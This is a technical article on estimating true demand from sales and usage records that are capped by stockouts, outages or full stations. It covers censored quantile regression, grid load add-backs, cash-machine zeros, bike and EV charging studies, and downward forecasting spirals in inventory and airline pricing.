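A neural network can also learn from the censored likelihood. *In-Context Learning for Data-Driven Censored Inventory Control* (2026) trains one to predict the next record from the records before it. Other networks forecast quantiles directly without having to assume a distribution, so they need a different treatment of sold-out days.

The usual *quantile loss* for the 90% quantile adds 0.9 for each unit by which the forecast is too low and 0.1 for each unit by which it is too high. The forecast with the lowest average loss is the one that demand stays below 90% of the time.

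Suppose the bakery's daily demand has a mean of 100 rolls and a standard deviation of 20. It bakes 90 rolls on half of its days, chosen at random, and 160 on the others. The true 90% quantile of demand is 126. Training on recorded sales gives 117, because demand on sold-out days is recorded as exactly 90. Excluding the sold-out days gives 122.

For a sold-out day, it is clear how to charge a forecast below 90, because demand was certainly higher. A forecast of 120 is the difficult case, since demand may have been on either side of it. The statistician Stephen Portnoy's method, published in 2003, splits such a day into two partial observations. One sits at the recorded 90 and the other at a very large value that stands for "above the forecast". If q is the probability that demand is below the recorded value, and τ is the quantile that the network is learning, the weight on the recorded value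 is

w = (τ − q) / (1 − q),

and the very large value gets 1 − w.

Demand is below 90 on 31% of days, so for the 90% quantile w is (0.90 − 0.31)/0.69, or 0.86. This is the probability that demand on a sold-out day was below the 90% quantile. Across all the days when the bakery baked 90, the share counted as below the quantile is then 0.31 + 0.69 × 0.86 = 0.90, as it should be. The best forecast of the 90% quantile becomes 126. For the median, w is 0.28.

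The value of q depends on the demand distribution, which the network has not yet learned. The standard solution estimates the quantiles one after another from the lowest upwards, and would need a separate network for each. In *Censored Quantile Regression Neural Networks for Distribution-Free Survival Analysis*, Pearce, Jeong and colleagues (2022) train a single network that outputs all the quantiles. At each training step, they find the output closest to the recorded value and use its quantile as q. If the network currently forecasts a 30% quantile of 91 and a 40% quantile of 96, a sell-out at 90 gets a q of 0.30. They show that this is a form of the EM algorithm and that a wrong weight pushes the forecasts in the direction that corrects it, but they do not prove that training reaches the best possible fit. Their method trained 12 to 34 times as fast as separate networks, with similar accuracy.

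Pearce and colleagues also trained networks without the censored records, and the resulting forecasts were systematically too low, most of all at high quantiles. The split loss gave the best-calibrated forecasts on 10 of 12 real datasets, many of them medical.

The very large value cannot make up for missing data. If the bakery baked 90 rolls every day, the loss for the 90% quantile would be the same for every forecast between 90 and the large value, so training could not identify the correct forecast, 126. Pearce and colleagues found that 1.2 times the largest reading worked reasonably well as the large value, but here that is 108, which is below 126. They advise care where the upper quantiles are undefined. The method avoids the Tobit model's assumption about the shape of demand, but it needs some days with enough stock to show the upper part of the demand distribution.

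### Meituan's test

The largest test of this loss on retail sales is in *A Deep Learning Framework for Quantile Demand Forecasting in E-commerce* (Ye, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which uses October and November 2023 sales from two grocery platforms run by the Chinese delivery company Meituan. Stock capped 19.8% of the 8.52 million records from Youxuan, where neighbours buy in groups, and 18.5% of the 18.07 million from Maicai, an online supermarket.

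The researchers extended the split to unplanned promotions, which affected 4% and 6% of the records. They wanted to forecast demand without promotions, so they treated sales during a promotion as an upper bound on that demand and split those days between the recorded value and a very low one. The network used past traffic, sales and prices. They trained it on 30 days and tested it on four later days.

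True demand on the sold-out days is unknown, so they scored calibration with a measure adapted to censored records. They also measured the width of the range between the 10% and 90% quantiles, because the narrower of two equally well-calibrated forecasts is more useful.

| Training method | Youxuan, calibration error | Youxuan, width | Maicai, calibration error | Maicai, width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
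| Capped and promotion records excluded | 0.049 | 76.7 | 0.17 | 9.8 |
| Censored likelihood, lognormal demand | 0.039 | 108.0 | 0.14 | 10.8 |
| Pearce and colleagues' method | 0.042 | 77.7 | 0.07 | 10.5 |
| Meituan's method | 0.040 | 76.4 | 0.05 | 10.3 |

Using the capped records instead of excluding them cut the calibration error by 70% on Maicai, with a slightly wider range, and by 18% on Youxuan. Assuming a lognormal distribution gave the best calibration on Youxuan, but with a range 41% wider than Meituan's. Pearce and colleagues' method, which handles stock caps but not promotions, achieved most of the improvement over exclusion. The comparison did not include a network trained on raw sales, so it does not show how much worse ignoring the caps would be.

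Ye and colleagues ran a seven-day live test that randomly assigned products from several warehouses to the new method or the company's existing algorithm. The new method left 8% less excess stock with the same share of products sold out. The test is stronger evidence than the calibration scores because it measured what the company wanted to improve. But one week is short, the paper gives no margin of error, and the two methods may have differed in more than their treatment of sell-outs.

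### When the stock limit depends on demand

Ye and colleagues assume that the number of units a shop has available is independent of demand, given the model's inputs. The assumption doesn't extend to sell-outs, which always depend on demand.

*Offline Dynamic Inventory and Pricing Strategy* (2025) calls this conditional non-informative censoring and considers it reasonable if customers don't know the stock level or don't react to it. That condition excludes cases where a full display attracts buyers, but a manager or supplier may still base decisions on information that the model lacks.

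Three small examples show what happens, each with days that look the same to the model.

- **Random stock.** Half of the days have a demand of 60 and half 120. The shop stocks 80 or 140 units at random.
- **A well-informed manager.** Of ten days, five have a demand of 60, four have 100 and one, a festival, has 140. The manager stocks 200 for the festival and 80 otherwise.
- **Rain.** Of ten days, six are dry, with a demand of 100 and a stock of 120. On four rainy days customers order 160, but late lorries leave the shop with only 80.

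| Example | True average demand | Recorded sales | Sold-out days excluded | Split method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random stock | 90 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Well-informed manager | 84 | 76 | 73 | 100 |
| Rain | 124 | 92 | 100 | 100 |

The split method behaves like the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which moves the weight of sold-out days to days with higher readings. This is correct when stock is random. In the manager example, it moves the weight of four fairly busy days to the festival, and the resulting estimate is further from the truth than recorded sales. In the rain example, it moves the weight to dry days, and the estimate is much too low but still closer to the truth than recorded sales.

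Adding a rain indicator to the model would not correct this, because stock sold out at 80 on all four rainy days and the demand of 160 was never recorded.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded factors may violate the assumption, but argue that price and promotion data capture the main ones. Their argument is good if an algorithm set the stock from the same data that the model uses, because nothing else could then link the limit to demand. Manual changes, supplier rationing and bad weather weaken it. Wang and colleagues found that sell-outs at another Chinese grocer were more common in rain, and weather is not among Meituan's inputs. Rain would violate the assumption only if it also reduced the stock.

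None of the offline tests could have detected a violation of the assumption. In Meituan's simulation, the researchers drew the limits at random, independently of demand. The calibration measure they used on the real records relies on the same assumption as the training. The live test did not rely on the assumption, but it compared whole systems, so it cannot show how well the assumption held.

A shop with hourly records can check whether its stock levels were unrelated to demand by comparing sales in the first hours of days with the same model inputs but large or small opening stocks. Few products have sold out by then, so early sales should be about equal if stock and demand were unrelated. If early sales are higher on days with more stock, the manager probably knew something about demand that the model's inputs left out, or the fuller shelf attracted customers. A cleaner test is to raise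 the stock on randomly chosen days and see whether demand matches the forecast.

The forecaster can also relax the independence assumption gradually. The method of Chen and colleagues puts a limit on the odds ratio between hidden and visible days. A limit of one corresponds to independence, and the forecaster can raise it to see when the best order changes.

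## How are outages of power grids, cash machines and charging points handled?

The operator of a machine or a power grid usually knows why the service stopped. That helps the forecaster, because the right treatment depends on the cause.

| Cause of the outage | Link with the hidden demand | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Planned maintenance | Follows the calendar, since engineers prefer quiet hours | Mark as missing, in a model with hour and weekday effects |
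| Random failure | None, or a weak one through wear | Mark as missing |
| Failure caused by high demand | Strong, since the busiest hours disappear | Estimate the unserved demand, or treat the reading as a lower bound |

When maintenance is done at quiet times, the remaining data shows higher demand than the true average, as with the cash machine that engineers took offline every second Monday. Including hour and weekday effects in the forecasting model corrects this.

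Failures that look random often depend on use. Suppose a cash machine serves 100 customers on each weekday and 300 on each weekend day. One withdrawal in 2,000 jams it, and the owner marks the whole day as missing. The data then lack about 5% of weekdays and 14% of weekend days. The remaining days average 153 customers, while true demand averages 157. Averaging each day of the week separately removes most of this small error.

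Weekday effects are not enough if high demand itself causes the outage, because the highest values are then missing for every day of the week.

### Adding back unserved electricity

*Load* is the power that customers draw at a given moment. When demand threatens to exceed generation, the grid operator cuts off some customers to keep the whole network from collapsing, so metered load shows only what the remaining customers used. EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, notes that recorded demand falls in an outage even though customers may want more electricity.

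Operators therefore estimate the missing load and add it back before they forecast. PJM (2026), which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern US states, sets out the rules in its load-forecasting manual. Its model forecasts *unrestricted load*, which is metered load plus several estimates, including rooftop solar output and the load that customers did not draw because of a restriction. The manual treats three kinds of restriction differently:

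- **Loss of supply.** The local distribution company estimates the hourly load that would have occurred without the outage and explains its method in writing. The rule excludes ordinary local faults, so small outages stay in the record.
- **Lower voltage.** Operators can reduce load slightly by lowering the voltage. PJM assumes that a 5% voltage cut removes 1.7% of the load, so an area that would have drawn 10,000 MW loses 170 MW.
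- **Paid reductions.** Some customers agree to use less in an emergency. For some of them, PJM compares metered load with an estimate of normal use, which may come from a similar day among the previous ten, from a regression on the weather, or from the hours before and after the event. The last method skips the first full hour afterwards, which should keep out most of any catch-up spike.

For other paid customers, PJM subtracts metered load from the customer's assigned share of the system peak. This can add back too much demand. Suppose a factory's share is 10 MW, but it would have used only 7 MW on the day of the emergency, and it cuts to 5 MW. Ignoring losses in the wires, the formula gives a reduction of 5 MW instead of the true 2 MW, so the corrected record shows 10 MW of demand instead of 7 MW. PJM acknowledged in its *Load Drop Estimate Guidelines Problem Statement* (2024) that such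 calculations could make the load forecast less accurate. The 2026 manual keeps the formula but also allows PJM to use other estimates of the hourly reduction.

The add-back also changes which days count as peaks. PJM uses unrestricted load to find the five highest daily peaks on summer working days, then allocates capacity costs based on those peaks. If PJM used metered load alone, emergency cuts that lowered the hottest day's load from 150,000 to 142,000 MW could drop that day out of the top five.

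A demand figure with unserved demand added back is partly an estimate, so a Kalman filter can give it less weight than a measurement. In the running example, an ordinary reading had a weight of 30/100, or 0.30. If the estimate of unserved demand has a standard deviation of 10 units, it adds 100 to the noise variance and the weight falls to 30/200, or 0.15.

### India's published shortfall

India's Central Electricity Authority publishes the country's unserved demand. Its *Load Generation Balance Report 2026-27* lists a requirement of 1,707,493 million kilowatt-hours for the year to March 2026 and a supply of 1,706,985 million, a shortfall of 508 million, or 0.03% of the requirement. At the national peak, 28 MW out of 245,444 MW went unserved, but the northern region fell 563 MW short at its own peak.

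At this scale, adding the unserved energy back to demand hardly affects the national forecast. The authority had forecast a requirement of 1,850,211 million kilowatt-hours, but the actual figure was 7.7% lower because of unforeseen summer weather. That error was about 280 times the unserved energy.

The Central Electricity Authority (2026) reports that 887 million kilowatt-hours, or 0.14% of the requirement, were not supplied from April to July 2026. That is more than in the whole previous year. These figures come from state utilities, so an unreported cut on a local line would make demand look lower. Where a state's requirement comes out below the energy supplied, the authority sets the two equal.

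Shortages also vary by time of day. According to Down To Earth's *Power demand tracker* (2026), India's demand on 24 May 2026 peaked at 247.9 GW at 10:36 pm, after solar generation had stopped. There was a shortage of 0.45 GW that night and none during the day. A forecaster who excluded every hour with a shortage would exclude that day's peak.

### Texas in February 2021

In February 2021, extreme cold raised heating demand in Texas and shut down power plants, and the state's grid operator, ERCOT, cut power to millions of people. The cuts reached about 20,000 MW at their worst. ERCOT (2021) recorded a winter peak of 69,692 MW on the evening of 14 February, a few hours before the cuts began. That figure therefore measures actual demand at that moment but gives little information about demand in the colder hours that followed.

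One way to estimate demand during power cuts is to add the load the operator cut to the metered load. This misses demand lost when customers had outages for other reasons or used less because the authorities asked them to. Another way is to fit a model of demand against temperature in hours without cuts and apply it to the temperatures during the cuts. For the February 2021 Texas winter storm, S&P Global (2021) gives a peak demand of 76,800 MW and reports that researchers at Texas A&M University put it above 80,000 MW. The recorded peak was 9% below the lower figure.

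Marking the hours with power cuts as missing would leave 69,692 MW as the highest reading, even though demand was at least 7,000 MW higher. It would also remove the hours for which planners build reserve capacity, although skipping outages is usually safe for a broken machine.

Adding temperature to the model helps only if demand responds to severe cold as it does to mild cold. Suppose demand rises by 1,000 MW for each degree below zero down to −5 °C, and by 1,500 MW for each further degree because electric backup heaters switch on. If the operator cut customers off in every hour below −5 °C, a model fitted to the remaining hours would forecast an increase of 12,000 MW at −12 °C instead of the true 15,500 MW.

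Raw records can also make two different storms look alike. Hourly demand peaked at 68,862 megawatt-hours during a cold snap the following winter, when the power stayed on. That was less than 1% below the recorded 2021 peak of 69,215 cited by EIA, but 10% below the reconstructed peak of 76,800.

ERCOT's most extreme scenario for the next winter was a peak of 72,772 MW, about 4,000 MW below the lower estimate for the previous winter's storm. S&P Global reports that ERCOT had modelled this peak on a 2011 storm that also caused widespread blackouts. If ERCOT used metered load from 2011 without adding back the demand that went unserved, the 2011 blackouts also lowered the new forecast.

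### Zeros from household meters

A zero from a household electricity meter can have three artificial causes, and each needs a different correction.

If only the data link fails, the meter keeps counting. Suppose a household uses 12 kWh a day and the link is down for three days. The log may then show three zeros followed by a reading of 48. That total is correct, so the forecaster should spread it over the four days. Marking the zeros as missing but keeping the 48 as one day's use would cause the same error as a catch-up spike.

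If a meter stops working, the household still uses electricity but the meter doesn't record it, so the forecaster should mark those days as missing. In a power cut, the zero is an accurate reading of consumption, but it doesn't show how much electricity the household would have used. Simultaneous zeros on neighbouring meters suggest a power cut, while a zero on only one meter suggests a fault or an empty home with the main switch off.

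Faulty household meters distort demand figures for an energy supplier that adds up its customers' meters. If 50 of 1,000 similar homes have dead meters, the total is 5% too low, but dividing it by the 950 working meters gives the correct average per home. Regional forecasts like PJM's are not affected, because PJM calculates load from power plant output and the flows between networks.

PJM has a separate rule for a meter that fails while a customer is reducing its load in an emergency. The company that manages the reduction may submit data from a comparable site, provide an engineering analysis, or repeat the reduction under similar conditions. It must also prove that the meter failed and that the customer cut its use. Otherwise PJM counts no reduction.

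### Cash machines and the NN5 competition

The best-known public data on cash machines comes from the NN5 forecasting competition of 2008. Entrants received about two years of daily withdrawals from 111 machines in England and forecast the next 56 days for each. The series have strong weekly patterns and contain both missing values and zeros. The data does not include the reasons for the zeros. A machine may have run out of notes, broken down or stood in a closed building.

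Later studies that used the series as a benchmark commonly replaced each missing day with the median for the same weekday, and some did the same with zeros. This works well when a machine's keypad fails on an ordinary day, but poorly when the machine runs out of cash.

Suppose a bank loads £30,000 into a machine on Thursday morning before a payday weekend and refills it on Monday. Customers want £8,000 on Thursday, £14,000 on Friday, £12,000 on Saturday and £6,000 on Sunday. The machine runs out on Saturday after paying out £8,000 that day, and it records no withdrawals on Sunday. On ordinary weekends, customers take £10,000 on Saturday and £5,000 on Sunday.

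| Treatment | Saturday | Sunday | Weekend total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True demand | £12,000 | £6,000 | £18,000 |
| Readings kept | £8,000 | £0 | £8,000 |
| Median fill for the zero only | £8,000 | £5,000 | £13,000 |
| Median fill for both days | £10,000 | £5,000 | £15,000 |

The fill corrects the obvious zero but leaves Saturday's partial reading in place unless the forecaster checks when the cash ran out. Even if the fill replaces both days, it estimates a payday weekend from ordinary ones. If the machine runs out every payday, the record never shows full payday demand, and the bank will keep loading too little.

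Studies that apply the same fill before comparing forecasting methods can show which method does best on repaired data, but not how much the repair improved accuracy. Zeros in the test period can also raise a method's error, because the competition's scoring rule divided each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. Any positive forecast for a day with a zero therefore scores an error of 200%. One such day among 56 adds about 3.6 percentage points to a machine's average error, which was about 20% for the best entries. Part of a method's score may therefore depend on how many outages fell in the test period.

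### Full chargers and empty bike stations

A charging station with two plugs cannot record more than two cars charging at once, and a bike station without bikes records no pick-ups, however many people want to use them. When these limits are reached, recorded use is a lower bound on demand, and the censored likelihood applies.

To forecast charging demand, the forecaster has to know how many plugs were occupied as well as how much energy they delivered. A car that has finished charging but stays parked blocks a plug while drawing no power, so the energy reading can be low when the station is full. Broken plugs cause a similar error. If one of four plugs is broken and the other three are busy, the station is full, but a forecaster who assumes four working plugs will treat three as the exact demand.

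Hüttel, Rodrigues and Pereira (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, estimated how often this happens. They used GPS records of 32,664 petrol and diesel cars in the Copenhagen area from autumn 2019 to simulate where the cars would have charged if they had been electric. The table shows the share of hours in which the city's chargers could not meet all demand, under three rules for a busy charger.

| What drivers do | 1% of cars electric | 3% | 5% |
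|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in line | under 0.1% | 4.9% | 16.4% |
| Leave if the station is full, with a three-hour limit on charging | 4.1% | 33.2% | 56.9% |
| Leave if the station is full, with no time limit | 8.3% | 53.2% | 70.5% |

Drivers' behaviour matters as much as the number of cars. If drivers wait for a charger, most of their demand is still recorded, but at a later hour, whereas if they leave, it isn't recorded at all. The simulation left out home charging, so it probably overstates the need for public chargers in residential areas.

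Hüttel and colleagues then trained neural networks on the simulated charging records and scored them against the simulated true demand. With 5% electric cars and no time limit, a censored version of the quantile loss cut the error by 14%. With 3% electric cars the gain was about 3%, and there was almost no gain when drivers waited in line. They also tested the case of an operator that sees only its own 10% share of the market and treats the rest as hidden demand. The censored loss cut the error by 16%, but a range meant to contain 90% of demand contained only 39%, which is too unreliable for planning new chargers. The study did not test leaving out the hours when chargers were full, and it left faulty equipment to future research.

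Gammelli, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) made the comparison with leaving data out in an earlier study of bikes, *Estimating Latent Demand of Shared Mobility through Censored Gaussian Processes*. They used 379 days of rentals from Donkey Republic, a bike-sharing company in Copenhagen, and grouped 32 pick-up points into three areas with a 200-metre radius, roughly the distance users will walk for a bike. They marked each day on which an area had no bikes at some moment (20–40% of days) and treated the recorded rentals as true demand. They then removed a fixed share of the rentals on the marked days and tested how well three versions of a flexible statistical model recovered the original figures. The table gives the typical error for the first area, in rentals per day.

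| Share of rentals removed on marked days | Readings kept | Marked days left out | Censored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.31 | 9.03 | 8.73 |
| 50% | 10.07 | 9.03 | 8.44 |
| 90% | 13.14 | 9.03 | 9.04 |
| 100% | 14.03 | 9.03 | 9.28 |

The censored model did best when the marked days lost between 20% and 80% of their rentals. When those days lost all their rentals, leaving them out was slightly better, as expected for full-day outages. In the top row, keeping the readings was best because the researchers had removed no rentals, so the marks were misleading. The test can't show how many customers Donkey Republic really lost, because the recorded rentals on those days were already too low.

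Gammelli and colleagues found a similar advantage for the censored model with taxi pick-ups near LaGuardia airport in New York. In central Manhattan, the censored model and the one that left out the affected periods performed almost equally well, because demand there followed a regular pattern, so ordinary days were enough to infer demand in the missing periods.

### When users go to the next station

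Users who find no bike may walk to another pick-up point or give up, and *How does Bike Absence Influence Mode Shifts Among Dockless Bike-Sharing Users?* (2025) notes that the system records neither as unmet demand. If they walk to another point, the count there overstates demand at that point. A censored model that treats each pick-up point separately raises its estimate for the empty one but takes the inflated count at the other as exact demand.

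*Diffusion-aware Censored Gaussian Processes for Demand Modelling* estimates demand at all stations together. The model moves each station's unmet demand to its neighbours, with more going to closer ones, and allows for some users giving up. It then compares each station's reading with its own demand plus the arrivals from elsewhere. The paper tested the model on four New York bike stations, with artificial shortages, and on four weeks of simulated charging in the Copenhagen district of Frederiksberg. The table shows the share of the variation in true demand that each model explained on test data.

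| Data | Recorded use treated as demand | Censored model | Censored model with transfer | Model trained on true demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bikes | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Charging | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.94 |

On both datasets, allowing for transfers improved the forecasts more than the censored likelihood did on its own. The charging result is the better evidence because its data came from a separate simulation of individual drivers, whereas the bike test moved users between stations by the same process that the model assumes. Even with transfers, the charging model was far from the 0.94 possible with true demand. The method also requires data on the available supply at every station and time, while an ordinary censored model only requires the affected readings to be marked.

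Bike records contain another clue, which is how long each returned bike stays before somebody takes it. Yang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Real Demand Using a Flipped Queueing Model*, treat the bikes as a queue waiting for users. If users arrive at random and more of them want bikes than return them, then approximately

demand per hour = returns per hour + 1 / (average waiting time of a bike, in hours).

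Suppose 100 bikes an hour come back to a station and each waits 1.2 minutes, or 0.02 hours, on average. Demand is then 100 + 1/0.02 = 150 users an hour, but the station records only about 100 pick-ups an hour because it can't lend more bikes than it receives. Under these assumptions the station is empty a third of the time, so dividing 100 pick-ups by the two thirds of the time with bikes also gives 150, as in the umbrella kiosk calculation. The waiting times are therefore most useful when the log doesn't directly show when the station was empty.

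In simulations with 100 returns an hour and space for 20 bikes, the formula's estimates averaged 109 when true demand was 105, and 195 when true demand was 195. The formula tends to overestimate when returns and demand are nearly equal. Yang and colleagues' slower version, which also estimates the true rate of returns, gave 106 when true demand was 105. The simulated users and bikes arrived at random at steady rates, as the method assumes. A train that delivers 40 commuters at once would violate this assumption.

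Studies of charging demand still often start from completed transactions. *Spatio-temporal modelling of electric vehicle charging demand* (2026) bases its forecasts on Scottish charging records from October 2022 to April 2025. Such records contain only the charging that drivers managed to get, so an operator deciding where to add plugs also needs a log of when each plug was occupied or broken.

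## What happens when the forecast sets the next stock level?

When a shop uses its forecast to decide how much to stock, the forecast limits how much demand its sales records can show. If the forecast is too low, the shelf empties early, recorded sales fall short of demand, and the shop bases its next forecast on those sales.

Suppose customers want either 80 or 120 units of a fresh product each day, with equal odds, so average demand is 100. The shop throws away leftovers every evening and sets each month's daily stock to the previous month's average daily sales. It starts with a daily stock of 100. In the first month, it sells 80 units on quiet days and all 100 on busy days, so recorded sales average 90, and that becomes the daily stock for the second month.

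| Month | Daily stock | Average recorded sales | Average unmet demand per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 2 | 90 | 85 | 15 |
| 3 | 85 | 82.5 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 82.5 | 81.25 | 18.75 |
| Eventually | 80 | 80 | 20 |

Each month the stock moves half the remaining distance towards 80. In the end the shop sells out every day, yet its record looks ideal because sales match the forecast exactly. In the first month the forecast was right, but comparing it with sales made it look ten units too high.

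Averaging the whole record instead of the latest month slows the fall in stock but doesn't stop it. The distance between the stock level and 80 halves, on average, each time the record grows fourfold. Marking the sold-out days as missing is worse, because only the days with a demand of 80 remain in the first month. The stock drops to 80 at once, every later day sells out, and the forecaster has nothing left to average.

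The censored likelihood nearly stops the fall. If the forecaster assumes normal demand with a standard deviation of 20, the estimates after successive months are 97.5, 96.6 and 96.2, and they settle at 96. The remaining four-unit shortfall comes from assuming a normal distribution when demand takes only two values.

### The spiral in airline seats

Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, analysed a loop of this kind in ticket sales. An airline with a cheap fare and a full fare holds back some seats, the *protection level*, for full-fare customers. Littlewood's rule, a standard formula, sets that number from the probability distribution of full-fare demand, which the airline estimates from past full-fare sales. But some customers who would pay the full fare buy a cheap ticket when they can. The more cheap seats the airline offers,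 the fewer full-fare tickets it sells, so its estimate of full-fare demand falls and it offers still more cheap seats.

A conference abstract by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) gives an example with 100 seats and fares of 1 and 0.70. On average, 50 customers want only the cheap fare, 50 will take either fare and 50 want only the full fare, and they arrive in that order. The best protection level, meaning the number of seats reserved for the full fare, is 95. An airline that wrongly assumes 75 customers for each fare would calculate a level of 70 and lose some revenue. If it keeps updating its estimate from recorded sales, it does much worse. In ten simulated runs that began at 100, the protection level fell to zero, the worst possible value. At that level the flight would earn about 71, against about 96 at best.

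Counting the full-fare customers the airline turned away would not fix this, because that count also depends on how many cheap seats the airline had offered. A bakery that replaces premium loaves with cheap ones whenever premium sales fall has the same problem. It needs to model how customers choose between the loaves as well as correct for sell-outs.

### Safety stock

Most shops stock more than average demand. A common rule adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean, 0.84 for a service level of 80% and 2.33 for 99%. Suppose demand is normal and the shop calculates the mean and standard deviation from the sales it recorded at its previous stock level. Stockouts cap those sales, which makes both figures too low. But the extra stock also lets the shop record more of the demand, so the stock level settles instead of falling indefinitely.

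| Target service level | Stock that meets the target | Stock at which the loop settles | Service level there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 110 | 92 | 35% |
| 80% | 117 | 106 | 63% |
| 90% | 126 | 121 | 85% |
| 99% | 147 | 146 | 99% |

A shop that aims to cover demand on 99% of days sees nearly all demand and hardly needs to correct its sales data for stockouts. Without that correction, a shop that aims for 70% ends up covering demand on about a third of days.

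Pedregal, Trapero and Holgado (2024), in *Tobit Exponential Smoothing*, simulated this feedback loop using one year of daily hobby-department sales, totalled across Walmart's Wisconsin stores, as true demand. Each day's forecast and its estimated spread set the next day's stock, and the model then received only the sales that this stock allowed. They compared ordinary Holt-Winters smoothing with their Tobit version, which corrects the update on sold-out days.

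| Target service level | Bias, ordinary | Bias, Tobit | Service level achieved, ordinary | Service level achieved, Tobit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | collapsed | −1.3 | collapsed | 75.0% |
| 80% | −42.3 | −6.6 | 69.4% | 85.1% |
| 90% | −16.0 | −8.3 | 90.2% | 92.9% |
| 95% | −11.8 | −9.3 | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| 99% | −9.9 | −9.1 | 98.9% | 98.9% |

At the 70% target, stock covered demand every day for about the first five weeks. Then both models made a poor forecast. The ordinary model lost sales, treated the low sales as low demand, ordered less, and never recovered.

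The Tobit version orders more, so it also leaves more stock unsold. At the 80% target it cut lost sales from 10,817 units to 4,349 but raised leftover stock from 31,148 to 46,842. An 80% target suits a product for which a lost sale costs four times as much as a leftover unit. With that ratio, and in units of the cost of one leftover item, the total is 74,416 for the ordinary version and 64,238 for the Tobit version, a saving of 14%. At 90%, where a lost sale should count nine times as much, the totals are 83,250 and 83,562, so the correction saved nothing. At 95% and 99% the totals also differ by less than 1%.

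The test therefore supports using the correction in shops that accept frequent sell-outs, but gives little reason to use it in shops that rarely run out. It covers only one series with fairly stable demand, so ordinary smoothing could collapse at a different point for another product.

### Planners who read sales as demand

People can create the same loop without any software. In *Biased Judgment in Censored Environments*, Feiler, Tong and Larrick (2013) gave the name *censorship bias* to people's tendency to rely too heavily on a censored sample when they judge the whole population. Feiler's dissertation, *Managerial Decision Making in Censored Environments* (2012), written partly with the same colleagues, gives the demand experiments in full.

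In the first, 108 undergraduates estimated average demand for a newspaper from 30 periods of sales. They knew demand was normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100, and they saw which periods had sold out. True average demand was 575. Their estimates averaged 568 when there was enough stock to meet demand in three quarters of periods, 548 when there was enough for half, and 530 when there was enough for a quarter. A formula that Nahmias published in 1994 gave estimates close to the truth from the same sales, so the participants had the information they needed.

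In the second experiment, 76 business students chose their own stock for 30 periods, so each order limited what they could learn next. A leftover newspaper cost as much as a lost sale, so the best order was equal to average demand. Students who saw only sales underestimated average demand by 28 units and ordered 31 too few. Students who also saw demand underestimated the average by 4 units and ordered 7 too few, differences small enough to be due to chance. Students who knew average demand from the start ordered about the right amount, even if they saw only sales.

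The students' estimates and orders stayed low but did not spiral downward, showing no significant trend over the 30 periods. At the end, the plain average of their recorded sales was 66 units below true demand, and their final estimates were 30 below. They had corrected for more than half of the gap, which was probably enough to keep their estimates and orders from falling further.

A third experiment, with 147 MBA students, tested a simple remedy. After each period's sales, one group had to write down what they thought demand had been. The table shows how far the final answers were from true average demand.

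| What the group saw and did | Estimate of average demand | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Saw demand | −0.9 | +5.7 |
| Saw only sales | −38.2 | −36.8 |
| Saw only sales and wrote down an estimate of demand | −12.5 | +12.9 |

Writing down an estimate removed about two thirds of the bias. The group that did this ordered more than its own estimates justified. Feiler suggests they may have wanted to avoid sell-outs because sell-outs made estimating harder.

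Shop staff, who have more at stake than laboratory subjects and may know better, were more likely to cut a proposed order if the product had recently run out. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, a field study of an upmarket European supermarket chain, examined 20,787 daily ordering decisions for packaged meat and ready meals at three stores. Software proposed each order, and one employee per store and product group could change it. Employees cut 20.7% of proposals for products that had run out in the previous week, compared with 14.6% for other products. After adjustment for the size of the proposal, price, weather and other factors, a recent stockout still raised the chance of a cut by 1.9 percentage points, from a base rate of 8.6% of all decisions.

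Such cuts can undo the software's correction for lost sales. Ordering systems commonly estimate lost sales from the rate of sale before the shelf emptied, so after a stockout they may propose a larger order than recent sales seem to justify. An employee who treats those sales as demand will think the order is too large. However, the study did not measure what employees believed, and proposals that were large compared with the product's past orders triggered cuts more strongly than stockouts did.

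The predicted chance of a stockout was 37% when employees cut an order after a recent stockout and 15% when they cut one without a recent stockout. That gap overstates the harm from misreading sales because, by the model's coefficients, about 70% of it is associated with the earlier stockout itself, which raises the risk whether or not anyone cuts the order. The rest is the extra risk from cutting an order soon after a stockout.

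The researchers then simulated a rule that would block cuts within a week of a stockout. They used later data from two other stores, where employees had cut 842 proposals and the product had then run out 154 times. The rule would have blocked 128 cuts, 51 of which led to a stockout. They estimated that profit would rise 1.05% and holding costs 1.02%, for products whose unit profit was about four times their holding cost. Blocking all cuts of fewer than eight units would have prevented more stockouts but raised holding costs by more than it earned. These estimates come from past records and ignore customers who would have bought something else, so a live trial could show a smaller gain. Even so, a warning on the ordering screen would cost little and still let employees cut orders when they know demand is about to fall.

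### What the record cannot reveal

No method can recover the pattern of demand above the highest stock a shop has held. Once the stock in the spiral falls to 80, each day's record shows only that demand was at least 80. That fits the true pattern of 80 and 120, but also 80 and 300, or a constant 81. The oldest records, from the month when the stock was 100, are the most informative because they show that demand reached 100 on half of the days. A forecaster who keeps only recent data would discard that evidence.

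Kumar and Mouchtaki find that if a shop has always held the same limited stock, the Kaplan–Meier method's guarantee stops improving after a few tens of observations.

Demand can also stay hidden within the range that the record covers, if managers chose the stock using forecasts that nobody wrote down. Take again the log with a true zero on 20% of days, a sale of one unit on 20% and no stock on the rest, and the same costs (0.30 for an order, 0.20 for a leftover unit and 0.80 for a lost sale). If p is the probability of zero demand,

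cost of ordering = 0.30 + 0.20 × p,

cost of not ordering = 0.80 × (1 − p).

The first minus the second is p − 0.5, so ordering is better when p is below 0.5, and the wrong choice is worse by |p − 0.5|. The range of p depends on the limit Chen and colleagues put on the odds ratio between hidden and visible days.

| Largest odds ratio between hidden and visible days | Possible values of p | Largest loss from the wrong choice |
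|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 40–60% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 35–65% | 0.15 |
| 11 | 25–75% | 0.25 |

Chen and colleagues call the loss that no fixed ordering rule can rule out the *data debt* of the log.

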